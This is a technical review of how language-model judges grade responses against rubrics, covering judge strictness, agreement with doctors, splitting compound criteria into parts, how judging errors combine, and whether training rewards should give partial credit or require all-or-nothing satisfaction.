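Some judges also make little use of middle grades. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 artificial chatbot conversations with known labels. On four criteria with graded scales, it chose the exact label 38% to 58% of the time and came within one step 85% to 93% of the time, but its verdicts clustered toward the ends of the scale. Such a judge will pass or fail many partly met criteria even when the prompt offers a grade in between.

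The wording of the criteria also affected agreement in the study by Sharma and colleagues. Adding short examples raised agreement by 1 to 4 points, while using a language model to expand each criterion into one sentence of about 100 words lowered it by 15 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in meaning and emphasis. All-or-nothing reading may also have contributed. The model was told to add facts and fill in missing information, and a criterion with more parts is easier to fail, so a judge that applied the longer version correctly would reject reports that people had accepted under the original.

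### How well people agree

A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. Several studies have measured agreement between people on HealthBench's medical criteria, using the same macro F1 with two grades. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports agreement between doctors of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. The benchmark's original judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors at 0.709 overall, which is within that range.

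In the same paper, doctors disagreed on about 22.5% of cases. If two doctors label each case, a judge can match only one of them when they disagree, so it can match at most about 89% of the labels. Better questions might raise this limit somewhat, because the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high for conversations where more information could have reduced the uncertainty. But this difference explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

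*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, allows a closer comparison because it measures doctors and judges on the same items. On 52 English-language cases with 852 labels from doctors, the judges agreed with the doctors slightly less than the doctors agreed with each other (0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728). For the Japanese version, agreement between doctors was 0.756.

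These averages mix simple and compound criteria. Two doctors will rarely disagree about whether a reply names a drug, but may well disagree about whether "it could be risky for you" counts as a reason. A judge that is as reliable as a doctor on average could still be worse, or better, on criteria that a reply only partly meets.

### Judges that are stricter than people

The co-scientist study gives the clearest evidence that model judges are strict. Goel and colleagues had three large models grade the same plans as the experts, using the same seven checks, and compared each model's verdicts with the experts' majority view. The ranges cover plans from both the original and the trained model.

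| Judge | Agreed when experts accepted an item | Agreed when experts rejected an item |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31–34% | 96–98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46–49% | 89–91% |
| GPT-5 | 22–29% | 95–98% |

A judge that rejected everything would score 100% in the last column, so a high score there is not enough to show that a judge is accurate. But the verdicts aren't random. On the trained model's plans, Claude accepted 34% of the items that the experts accepted and only 4% of those they rejected. The figures imply that the experts had also accepted about 98% of the items that Claude accepted. Claude and the experts seem to have looked for similar things, but Claude applied a much stricter standard.

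Goel and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how people and models interpret partial fulfillment. The experts' habit of accepting imperfect items fits this explanation. A literal reading, which requires an item to pass all seven checks, would also produce low scores. An item with an independent 80% chance of passing each check would pass all seven only 21% of the time. On the full set of machine learning goals, the judges accepted between 18% and 36% of items for the original model.

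The judges probably followed the written guidelines more closely than the experts did, but the experts' verdicts may be a better guide to how useful the plans were. The experts gave the original model's plans an average of 7.3 out of 10 and the trained model's plans 7.9, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. Such a plan can still fail on most of its items under an all-or-nothing rule with seven checks.

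Missing parts may not account for much of the strictness. The judges agreed most on the first check, which asks whether the plan handles everything in the item. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.57 to 0.63 for this check, but only 0.20 to 0.35 for overlooked flaws and for the quality of the justification. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern when two judges graded reports from AI research agents. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing items. Judges seem to agree more about whether something is present than about whether it is good enough.

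### A judge that is more lenient than another

Liu and colleagues report what looks like the opposite result. Two judges rate each answer a model produces during training, and if their ratings are too far apart, the program masks the answer so that it has no effect on the training. Across four runs, the program masked 25.35% of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of the masked answers.

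This figure compares GPT-4o-mini with a DeepSeek model, not with people, so it shows which judge was more lenient but not which was closer to the truth. It also covers only the large disagreements, which exaggerates how consistent the difference is. In the medical experiments, the best threshold was 1.2 points on the five-point scale. If GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 0.77 points higher on average, and the gap were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.64, the two ratings would differ by more than the threshold for about a quarter of answers. GPT-4o-mini's rating would be higher for 99.6% of those, but DeepSeek's would still be higher for about one in nine of all answers.

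The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect leniency:

| | Goel and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Three large models with experts | GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek |
| Judge's task | List failed checks for each item | Rate the whole answer from 1 to 5 |
| Subject | Machine learning research plans | Medical and scientific questions |
| Answers | Before and after training | During training |
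| Selection | All graded items | Only large disagreements |

Different judges can give different scores even with the same prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models apply 931 criteria to reports by OpenAI's research agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the reports an average score of 0.620, and Gemini 3 Flash gave them 0.771. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so its leniency is weak evidence of how lenient the strongest judges available in late 2026 are.

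The prompts probably matter at least as much. Goel and colleagues made their judges look for weaknesses before giving a verdict, while Liu and colleagues asked for a quick overall impression. Their prompt contains no instruction to fail an answer that misses a part. It also lists the criteria without weights or labels, so the judge can't tell which are essential.

In one case that Liu and colleagues describe, an answer lacks one of two essential items. The correct choice for a physiology question is the hormone motilin, and the rubric also requires the answer to mention the migrating motor complex, the waves of contraction that sweep through the gut between meals. The model chose motilin but never named the complex in its explanation. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.00 and DeepSeek rated it 2.63.

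If these two items were the whole rubric, with equal weights, half credit would be a 3 on this scale and all-or-nothing scoring would give a 1. GPT-4o-mini gave three quarters of the available credit, and DeepSeek gave about two fifths. The prompt let each judge decide how much the missing item mattered, so neither broke a rule. DeepSeek's rating seems more reasonable because, as in the nursing exam, a right choice without its explanation may be a guess.

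In another case, GPT-4o-mini made a plain mistake in grading an answer about whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the answer concluded that overriding her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96.

Liu and colleagues chose these cases from the answers that the program had masked, so the cases don't show how often a judge overlooks a missing part. To measure that, researchers could take answers that meet every part of a criterion, delete the sentence that meets one part, and count how often each judge still returns "met". People would need to grade the shortened answers too, since a deletion sometimes leaves enough for a reader to infer the missing part.

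Training can also make an answer look better to one judge than to another. Liu and colleagues took HealthBench answers that GPT-4o-mini had graded and regraded them with GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge from a different developer. Scores fell by 0.7 points out of 100 for a model trained with a DeepSeek judge, 3.1 for one trained with GPT-4o-mini, and 5.1 for one trained with the larger GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini was evidently more generous to answers from models trained with either itself or GPT-4o as the judge. In the co-scientist study, by contrast, the large judges graded the trained model's plans about as strictly as the original model's. The trained model's rewards had come from a copy of itself, not from any of the three judges in the comparison.

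## Splitting a compound criterion into parts

Splitting a compound criterion forces the judge to give a verdict on each part, so it can't skip one unnoticed. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call the smallest criteria "atomic". Each is a single yes-or-no statement, so the judge decides whether the reply does something, rather than how well. Splitting helps catch omissions, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake and can change what the criterion means.

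### One requirement per criterion

The rule of atomicity is that each criterion should contain exactly one requirement. Shen and colleagues applied it to their criterion about George Washington. *Rubricon* illustrates the rule with a criterion that requires a response to include the Greek alphabet and state that it has 24 letters. A response that lists every letter but omits the number fails this criterion. If the writer splits the criterion in two, the response earns half the credit.

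*Rubricon* makes an exception for parts of an answer that are useful only together. Its example is a question asking for the coordinates of the Imperial Palace in Tokyo, where a longitude is of little use without a latitude. This is a good reason to withhold half credit, but the judge can still check each coordinate separately, and a program can then award the point only if both are right.

It isn't obvious where to stop splitting. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a language model split criteria repeatedly until a judge can assess each one independently. By that test, "Says to call a doctor the same day" should stay whole, because a criterion about the deadline makes no sense without the call.

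### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen and colleagues built a method around splitting, called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). It produces a separate rubric for each question in four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and eight sample answers, then proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the sample answers meet a criterion, the model writes two narrower ones.
3. Filters discard a new criterion if it overlaps or conflicts with an existing one, or if it favors a weak model's answer over a stronger model's.
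4. The splitting stops after 15 rejected proposals, and a formula reduces the weight of criteria whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together.

They tested the rubrics on two sets of paired answers, where the judge has to pick the better answer in each pair. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs on difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has about 10,200 pairs that people have compared. The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the better answer when it both wrote the rubrics and judged the pairs.

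| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| RRD with equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| RRD with weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% |

A rubric written from the question alone made the judge worse than having no rubric. Most of the improvement on JudgeBench came from showing the rubric writer sample answers, which added 23.9 points. Splitting and filtering added another 3.2 points, and adjusting the weights added 3.3. On PPE, splitting and filtering added 6.5 points.

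The full method's accuracy also depended heavily on the source of the sample answers, which came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Shen and colleagues used only GPT-4o's answers, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. Part of the gain may therefore come from Gemini's answers, which could show the rubric writer what a correct solution looks like.

RRD rubrics also worked better as training rewards. Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% on BiGGen Bench, a test of general assistant skills. It scored 79.2% after training with rubrics written in a single pass and 82.8% after training with RRD rubrics.

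These results are only indirect evidence for atomicity, because RRD splits a criterion when too many answers meet it, whether or not it is compound. A compound criterion that few answers meet can stay whole. In one published example about a malicious prosecution lawsuit, the final rubric still has a criterion that requires an answer to identify all four legal elements of the claim.

Splitting can also pull a rubric away from the user's request. In another example, the user wanted a sales email to be as short as possible. The rubric grew from 7 criteria to 30, most of which reward extra content, such as a case study, an analogy and a free website audit. An email that met most of the criteria would be much longer than the user wanted. Two of the 30 are about search engine rankings, so the overlap filter evidently missed a duplicate.

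### How errors combine

A judge that scores three parts separately can make three mistakes. Suppose it credits 10% of unmet parts and rejects 7% of met ones, its errors are independent, and a program passes a reply only if the judge credits all three parts. A reply that lacks one part passes if the judge credits the missing part and accepts the other two, which has probability 0.10 × 0.93 × 0.93, or 8.6%. A complete reply passes with probability 0.93<sup>3</sup>, or 80%, so about one in five complete replies fails.

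Whether splitting is an improvement depends on how accurate the single verdict it replaces is. Suppose half the replies are complete, the other half lack one part, and a single verdict on the whole criterion also rejects 7% of complete replies. Splitting then reduces total errors only if the single verdict passes more than 21% of the incomplete replies, which could easily happen with a judge that often overlooks missing parts. Splitting works less well for long checklists, because a judge with the same error rates would reject 52% of complete replies if the criterion had ten parts.

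Averaging the verdicts is more lenient. Complete replies score 0.93 on average and replies that lack one part score 0.65, close to the correct values of 1 and 0.67. The two rules rank replies about equally well. A complete reply beats one that lacks a part in 76% of comparisons under averaging and 73% under the all-parts rule. It loses in 3% and 2%, respectively, and the rest are ties.

In practice, a judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. The judge may be lenient toward a fluent reply or strict toward a confusing one, and this affects every verdict on that reply. The table shows how often each kind of reply passes when the program requires all three parts, both with independent errors and in the extreme case where one degree of leniency determines all three verdicts.

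| Reply | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all three parts | 80% | 93% |
| Lacks one part | 8.6% | 10% |
| Lacks two parts | 0.9% | 10% |
| Lacks all three parts | 0.1% | 10% |

Shared errors make the judge wrongly reject fewer complete replies, but they also remove most of the protection against very incomplete ones. For complete replies, independent errors are close to the worst case. If each of the three verdicts has a 7% chance of being a false rejection, independent errors reject about 20% of complete replies, and no pattern of correlation can reject more than 21%. If all the false rejections fall on the one reply in ten that is hard to read, and the judge rejects each met part of such a reply 70% of the time, it rejects about 10% of complete replies.

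Correlation also limits what a longer rubric can achieve. Shen and colleagues consider a judge that compares two answers by adding up *m* equally informative criteria. They show that its chance of picking the wrong answer is at most

exp(−*mμ*² / (2*σ*²[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*])),

where *μ* is how strongly each criterion points to the better answer, *σ*² is the noise in its verdict and *ρ* is the correlation between the noise in any two criteria. In this formula, *m* correlated criteria are worth only *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 criteria are worth about three, and no number of further criteria can bring the total above 3.3.

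Asking several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges have the error rates above and make errors independently, a majority vote on each part rejects 4% of complete replies instead of 20%, and passes 2.7% of replies that lack one part instead of 8.6%. Asking the same judge three times will help less, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes.

A panel also has to decide whether to vote on each part or on the whole reply. Suppose each of three judges rejects a different part of the ibuprofen reply. Every part passes two to one, so the reply passes if the panel votes on parts. But each judge thinks the reply is incomplete, so it fails unanimously if they vote on the whole. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma.

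### The conjunction paradox in evidence law

Legal scholars have argued about similar arithmetic for decades. In an American civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, give the example of a plaintiff who proves three elements of a negligence claim, breach of duty, causation and damages, each to a probability of 0.6. If the elements are independent, the probability that all three are true is only 0.216. She wins if the jury considers each element separately, even though her claim is probably false, and loses if the jury considers the claim as a whole.

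Cohen (1977) used this conjunction paradox in *The Probable and the Provable* to argue that legal proof doesn't follow ordinary mathematical probability. Schwartz and Sober think the paradox has little practical importance. In their view, a plaintiff must prove every element and still loses if the whole claim is improbable. They find that jury instructions in most American jurisdictions are compatible with this reading, although the forms on which juries record separate findings are less clear.

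They add that the elements of a claim are usually related, so multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 exaggerates the problem. For example, causation may have a probability of 0.6 overall but 0.9 if there was a breach. The probability of both is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, which is enough for a claim with only those two elements.

*Common Sense on Standards of Proof* proposes instead that a claim is as likely as its least likely element. The plaintiff with three elements at 0.6 then wins. In ordinary probability, the whole claim could be as high as 0.6 only if the elements are almost always true or false together. The proposal avoids this objection by treating the jury's beliefs as degrees of something other than probability.

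A language model judge that marks a part as met whenever its probability is above 0.5 faces the same choice. If a grader's doubts about three parts are independent, it would need a probability of about 0.79 for each part to be at least 50% sure that the reply meets all of them.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

A judge can also split the reply instead of the criterion. Many systems for checking facts do this by listing the claims in an answer and verifying each one. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared the two approaches. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out some of the reference counted as partially supported. Zhang tested four kinds of prompt:

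- Answer-side: list the claims in the answer and look for each one in the reference.
- Holistic: judge the answer as a whole for correctness, completeness and unsupported details, without listing claims.
- Reference-side: list the claims in the reference and check whether the answer covers each one.
- Two-sided: make both lists.

In the ibuprofen example, the doctor's criterion serves as the reference. An answer-side judge lists the reply's two claims, to stop the ibuprofen and to phone the doctor, and finds that both match the criterion. That list doesn't show that the reply left out the bleeding risk. A reference-side judge starts from the criterion's three parts and has to look for each one in the reply, including the bleeding risk.

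The clearest test used ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several interpretations. Zhang gave the judges two answers to each of 200 questions, one an exact copy of the reference and the other covering only the first half of the interpretations. The first three columns of figures show accuracy on all 400 answers, and the last shows Opus 4.6's accuracy on the incomplete ones.

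| Prompt | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Opus 4.6, incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-side | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 55.5% |
| Holistic | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Two-sided | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| Reference-side | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | 95.0% |

With the answer-side prompt, GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete, and Gemini Flash Lite only 12.5%. The original answer-side prompt didn't mention completeness, so Zhang tried a version that did. On a sample of 50 answers, Opus 4.6 stayed at 78% with that version, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the holistic prompt. Telling the judge to consider completeness evidently helps less than giving it a list of what the answer should contain.

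With the reference-side prompt, Opus 4.6 used an average of 631 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per ASQA answer, moderately more than the 493 it used with the holistic prompt. With the two-sided prompt, it used 852 tokens and was less accurate than with the reference-side one, perhaps because the list of correct claims distracted it from the missing ones.

Splitting the answer worked better when the problem was a false statement. In TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are mostly common misconceptions, Gemini Flash Lite scored 96.3% with the answer-side prompt and 93.0% with the holistic one. Opus 4.6 scored between 97% and 98.5% with all four prompts. On QAMPARI, where the reference is a list of names or other short answers, the holistic and reference-side prompts both exceeded 99% for every judge, and the answer-side prompt scored 1.75 to 7 points lower than the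 holistic one.

The ASQA result depends on what counts as a complete answer. Zhang made the incomplete answers by removing half of the reference, and a reference-side judge looks for almost exactly that kind of omission. As a check, Zhang personally labeled 60 answers, 20 from each dataset, and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all from ASQA. One answer gave the date the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified, December 6, 1865, while the reference also covered its passage by Congress. The original label was "partially supported", but Zhang marked the answer "supported" because it was factually correct.

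These nine changes reversed the prompts' ranking by accuracy. Under Zhang's labels, Opus 4.6 was right on 54 of the 60 answers with the answer-side prompt, 52 with the holistic one and 50 with the reference-side one. GPT-4.1's scores, in the same order, went from 49, 50 and 56 under the original labels to 54, 53 and 51 under Zhang's. Answer-side and holistic judging differ by only one or two answers, and the new labels are one person's opinion. Still, the results show that a judge that is excellent at finding omissions will look too strict to someone who doesn't mind them.

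Zhang also tested 100 answers written by language models. The reference-side judges accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers as complete, but nobody had checked whether those answers were complete. Zhang generated the shortened versions automatically, and 25 of them were just the full answer with an extra period. These labels are too unreliable to determine which prompt is best.

The safest way to score a compound criterion is to split the criterion itself, rather than a reference answer, into parts. A doctor who writes a three-part criterion has presumably decided that all three parts matter, whereas a reference answer usually contains incidental details that a good reply can omit.

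### Judging parts with and without context

A part can be hard to interpret on its own. "Gives the reason" means little unless the judge knows what the reply should explain. Qian and colleagues tested whether it helps to show each part with the broader criteria it came from. They arranged expert-written criteria for 1,500 questions into trees, with broad qualities at the top and atomic criteria at the bottom. They then edited correct responses to break particular criteria and checked that the edits didn't affect the others.

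The table shows the percentage of responses for which the judge flagged every broken criterion and no others. "Same branch" and "different branches" refer to edits that broke several criteria at once.

| Judge and criteria broken | Each part alone | With its parent criteria | Searching from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one | 26.8% | 30.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, same branch | 11.7% | 12.2% | 10.7% |
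| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, different branches | 23.9% | 28.2% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one | 33.9% | 37.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, same branch | 14.2% | 16.5% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, different branches | 40.6% | 41.9% | 38.5% |

These scores are low partly because the test is strict. A judge that gives the right verdict on 90% of criteria will get a list of 12 completely right only 28% of the time. Still, judging part by part doesn't guarantee that a judge will find what is missing. Both judges did worst when the broken criteria belonged to the same branch, which suggests that closely related parts are the hardest to tell apart.

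The scores rose by 0.5 to 4.3 points when the prompts included the parent criteria. To test whether longer prompts alone explained the gain, Qian and colleagues replaced the intermediate criteria with unrelated ones from the same level of a tree. The correct parents did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, though never by more than 2 points. Context therefore seems to help a little, and a rubric writer can easily include the original compound criterion beside each part.

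In a top-down search, the judge first picks the broad criteria that the response seems to violate, then checks only the parts below them. This method did no better than judging each part separately, and sometimes did much worse. If the judge wrongly clears a broad criterion, it never checks the parts below it. A grader who judges the whole requirement first, and checks its parts only if the response fails, would run the same risk.

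Qian and colleagues also compared four ways of adding up the verdicts, using pairs of responses that people had ranked. A plain weighted total matched people's preference 73.2% of the time with DeepSeek and 73.0% with Llama. The alternatives used weights based on the tree, RRD's adjustment for correlation, or both, and changed these figures by less than 2 points. All four schemes let a strong part make up for a weak one, so the comparison does not show how any of them would perform against a gate or a rule that requires every part.

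Listing the parts of a criterion does not ensure that a judge will consider them separately. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model break scoring guidelines into lists of shorter criteria, but each of the five judges still returned one overall score. They measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Listing the criteria lowered alpha from 0.577 to 0.556 on news summaries and raised it from 0.659 to 0.663 on chatbot dialogues. Alpha also fell from 0.375 to 0.358 on HealthBench, though there the study used the benchmark's existing criteria categories without splitting them.

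These changes are small, and only the first is clearly distinguishable from chance. They also do not show what would have happened if the judges had given separate verdicts. The list may have given the judges more points to disagree about but no rule for weighing them.

Han and Kim then rewrote the items on which the judges disagreed most. For the news summaries, this raised alpha to 0.646 but had no detectable effect on agreement with human experts. Judges can agree about each part and still all read it in a way its author didn't intend.

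A preliminary check in the same study shows that a judge can assess the parts of a criterion correctly and still return the wrong verdict. One HealthBench criterion has two steps. The judge must fail a reply if it asks follow-up questions, and also if it says what further information would be useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that a reply consisting only of a follow-up question failed the first step, but then returned a verdict of "met". If the judge had reported the two steps separately, a program would have combined them correctly.

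### Lost links and changed weights

Splitting can remove the connection between a claim and its reason. Suppose a rubric writer splits the ibuprofen criterion into three: "advises stopping ibuprofen", "mentions the risk of bleeding" and "says to call a doctor the same day". A chatbot replies, "Stop the ibuprofen, since it isn't helping your knee. Blood thinners can cause bleeding, so use a soft toothbrush. Call your doctor today about the pain." This reply meets all three new criteria but fails the original, because it doesn't tell the patient that ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely.

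The remedy is to add a separate criterion for the link, such as "gives bleeding as the reason to stop the ibuprofen". Shen and colleagues' final rubric for the malicious prosecution question includes a criterion like this, which requires the answer to explain how a student's reputation for dishonesty helps to prove malice and a lack of probable cause.

A reply that meets a link criterion also mentions bleeding, so the rubric may reward the same sentence twice. The rubric's writer can drop the criterion about mentioning bleeding or give the two a shared weight. An automatic filter may also delete the link criterion, because the prompt that Shen and colleagues use to find overlaps flags any criterion that is a narrower version of another. Judges may be less reliable on links than on simple mentions, as they were on justifications in the co-scientist study.

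Splitting a criterion can also change its share of the total score. Suppose the ibuprofen criterion is worth 6 points, and the only other criterion, also worth 6, is that the reply asks about kidney disease. If each of the three new criteria is worth 6 points, advice about ibuprofen goes from half of the total to three quarters. Dividing the original 6 points among them keeps it at half.

| Reply | Original, all-or-nothing | Three parts worth 6 each | Three parts worth 2 each |
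|---|---|---|---|
| Omits only the bleeding risk | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| Meets only the ibuprofen parts | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Meets only the kidney criterion | 50% | 25% | 50% |

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) uses a fixed total of this kind to study medical rubrics. It splits a criterion worth *P* points into *N* parts worth *P*/*N* each, leaves the rest of the rubric unchanged, and has the same judge grade the same responses before and after the split. It predicts that scores will rise when the parts are joined by "and", because partial credit becomes possible, and fall when they are joined by "or". For example, a reply that gives only the clinic's phone number fully meets "gives the phone number or email address", but would earn half the points after a split. A rubric writer should therefore leave "or" criteria whole, or have a program award full credit for any one part.

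The parts don't have to be worth equal points. A doctor who thinks the advice to stop matters most could give it 3 of the 6 points, the phone call 2 and the reason 1. To keep the original all-or-nothing score, a program can award the 6 points only when all three verdicts are "met", but judging errors will then make it reject complete replies more often.

The parts' weights still need a fixed total when RRD's adjustment for correlation is used. The adjustment calculates weights from how the verdicts vary together and doesn't account for three of the criteria having come from one. If the verdicts on the three parts have equal variance, correlate at 0.5 with each other and are unrelated to the kidney criterion, the formula gives each part a weight of 0.71 for every 1.0 on the kidney criterion. Together, the parts still count 2.1 times as much as the criterion they replaced.

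## Training models on partial credit or on full satisfaction

A developer who trains a model on part-by-part verdicts has to turn them into a reward, and the choice of method matters even if every verdict is correct. All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit both give a complete answer the highest reward, but only partial credit rewards the partly correct answers a model gives while it is learning. In some experiments, models trained on partial credit learned one part and stopped there, while models trained on all-or-nothing rewards sometimes learned nothing.

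Most of these experiments use instructions with several constraints, such as a request for a packing list that has fewer than 100 words, is in alphabetical order and names no brands. The instruction is the compound requirement, and each constraint is one of its parts.

### Two metrics used as rewards

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) compares the all-parts rule (its "all-or-nothing metric") with the equal-weight fraction (its "constraint satisfaction rate"). A packing list that is short and alphabetical but names a brand scores 0 on the first and 0.67 on the second.

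Each metric has a weakness as a reward. All-or-nothing rewards are sparse, because a weak model may never produce an answer that meets every requirement, which leaves it nothing to learn from. The satisfaction rate is ambiguous, because a list that breaks only the word limit gets the same reward as one that breaks only the rule about brands, although the two need different corrections.

The researchers trained three small models with each reward. A program checked constraints such as word limits, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged constraints such as tone. The table shows the percentage of instructions that each model fully satisfied, averaged over four benchmarks.

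| Model | Before training | Satisfaction rate as reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.7 | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 51.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.3 | 46.3 | 50.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward was ahead in 9 of the 12 individual comparisons. Three of the benchmarks also report the share of individual constraints met, and the all-or-nothing reward was ahead on that measure in 6 of 9 comparisons, which suggests that its lead isn't only due to the test using the same rule as the reward.

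The size of the advantage is less certain. The two largest gaps, of 8 and 10 points, both come from Llama, whose training on the satisfaction rate became unstable. Its answers became much less accurate during training, which the researchers attribute to the ambiguity of the reward. Qwen3-4B did equally well with either reward.

The researchers' own method adds part-by-part feedback to either reward. A second model predicts which tokens in an answer bear on each constraint, so if a packing list wrongly names a brand, most of the penalty falls on the brand name. The model can learn from this feedback even when every answer in a group is incomplete. Adding it to the all-or-nothing reward raised the three averages to 61.0, 54.7 and 53.1 and increased computing time by 8.5%. A developer can therefore reserve the main reward for complete answers and still use the verdicts on individual parts.

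### The AdvancedIF comparison

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li et al., 2025) tested the choice of reward on a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its benchmark has 1,645 conversations, each with an expert-written rubric. The rubrics average six to ten criteria, depending on the category. The three categories are complex instructions in a single message, instructions from earlier in the conversation, and instructions in the system prompt, which a developer gives the model before the conversation starts.

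The study compared an all-or-nothing reward, a fractional reward and a hybrid that averages the two. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model met every criterion.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Earlier messages | System prompt | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
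| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The reported averages fall steadily as the reward becomes more lenient, but two rows look doubtful. The hybrid's reported average is 55.7, but its three scores average 52.8. The 55.7 may have been copied from its score for complex instructions, which is the same. If 52.8 is right, the hybrid did slightly worse than the fractional reward. The fractional reward appears to have lowered the model's score by 11 points on complex instructions and raised it by 13 on instructions from earlier messages, which would be a strange effect for a scoring rule. Those two scores may be in each other's columns, since swapping them would give the row the same pattern as the others and leave its average unchanged. Whether or not these are errors, the all-or-nothing reward has the highest average, by at least 2.4 points.

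He and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing reward pushed the model toward meeting every criterion, which is also what the benchmark counts. A model trained on the fraction of criteria met might have scored better on a benchmark that reports that fraction. They also suggest that errors in the verdicts add more noise to a fractional reward. This second explanation is less convincing, because one wrong verdict changes a fractional reward slightly but can turn an all-or-nothing reward from 1 to 0.

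The final test used a different judge, o3-mini, from the one that supplied the rewards, so the scores are not just the training judge's opinion. But the comparison doesn't measure exploitation, meaning how much undeserved credit the model collected under each reward.

### Why training can settle on a mediocre answer

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer an explanation for why partial credit can hold a model back. It applies to policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In the simplest version, the model chooses among a fixed set of answers and gives each one a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. During training, the score of answer *y* changes at the rate

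*π*(*y*) × (*r*(*y*) − *V*),

where *π*(*y*) is the answer's current probability, *r*(*y*) is its reward and *V* is the model's average reward. An answer therefore gains quickly if it is both better than average and already common.

One of their simulations has five possible answers. The best has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. Three bad answers have a reward of −1 and a probability of 15% each. The average reward is 0, so training proceeds as follows:

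1. The best answer's score rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1, or 0.05, and the mediocre answer's at 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.
2. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the mediocre answer's rapid rise makes the best answer less likely at first.
3. Once the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The mediocre answer is no longer better than average, and the best answer is now so rare that its score barely moves.

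If the mediocre answer's reward were −1 instead, the average would start at −0.9. Only the best answer would be above average, so its probability would rise from the start.

Shang and colleagues prove that rewarding the mediocre answer can delay training by any length of time if the best answer's starting probability, *p*, is small enough. Training takes at least on the order of *p*<sup>−14/13</sup> with the mediocre reward and at most on the order of 1/*p* without it. However, the guaranteed ratio between these times grows very slowly as *p* shrinks, so making the best answer a million times rarer only about triples it.

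The theorem also assumes that the answers have nothing in common, so that learning one doesn't make another more likely. Answers to a compound requirement usually have a lot in common. A reply that omits the reason for stopping ibuprofen differs from a complete one by half a sentence, so a model that has learned the shorter reply is close to producing the complete one. Shang and colleagues show that learning a mediocre answer need not keep a model from learning the best one if the two are similar. If learning the mediocre answer makes the best one less likely, the model may never reach the best one. For example, if a request asks for a summary of fewer than 50 words that names all nine members of a board, learning to write very short summaries could make a model less likely to name everyone.

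GRPO can have a similar effect within a single group of answers. Suppose one of 16 answers meets both parts of a requirement, twelve meet only part A, and three meet neither. The table shows the advantage each answer receives.

| Answer | Partial credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both parts (1 answer) | +2.32 | +3.87 |
| Meets only part A (12 answers) | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Meets neither part (3 answers) | −1.81 | −0.26 |

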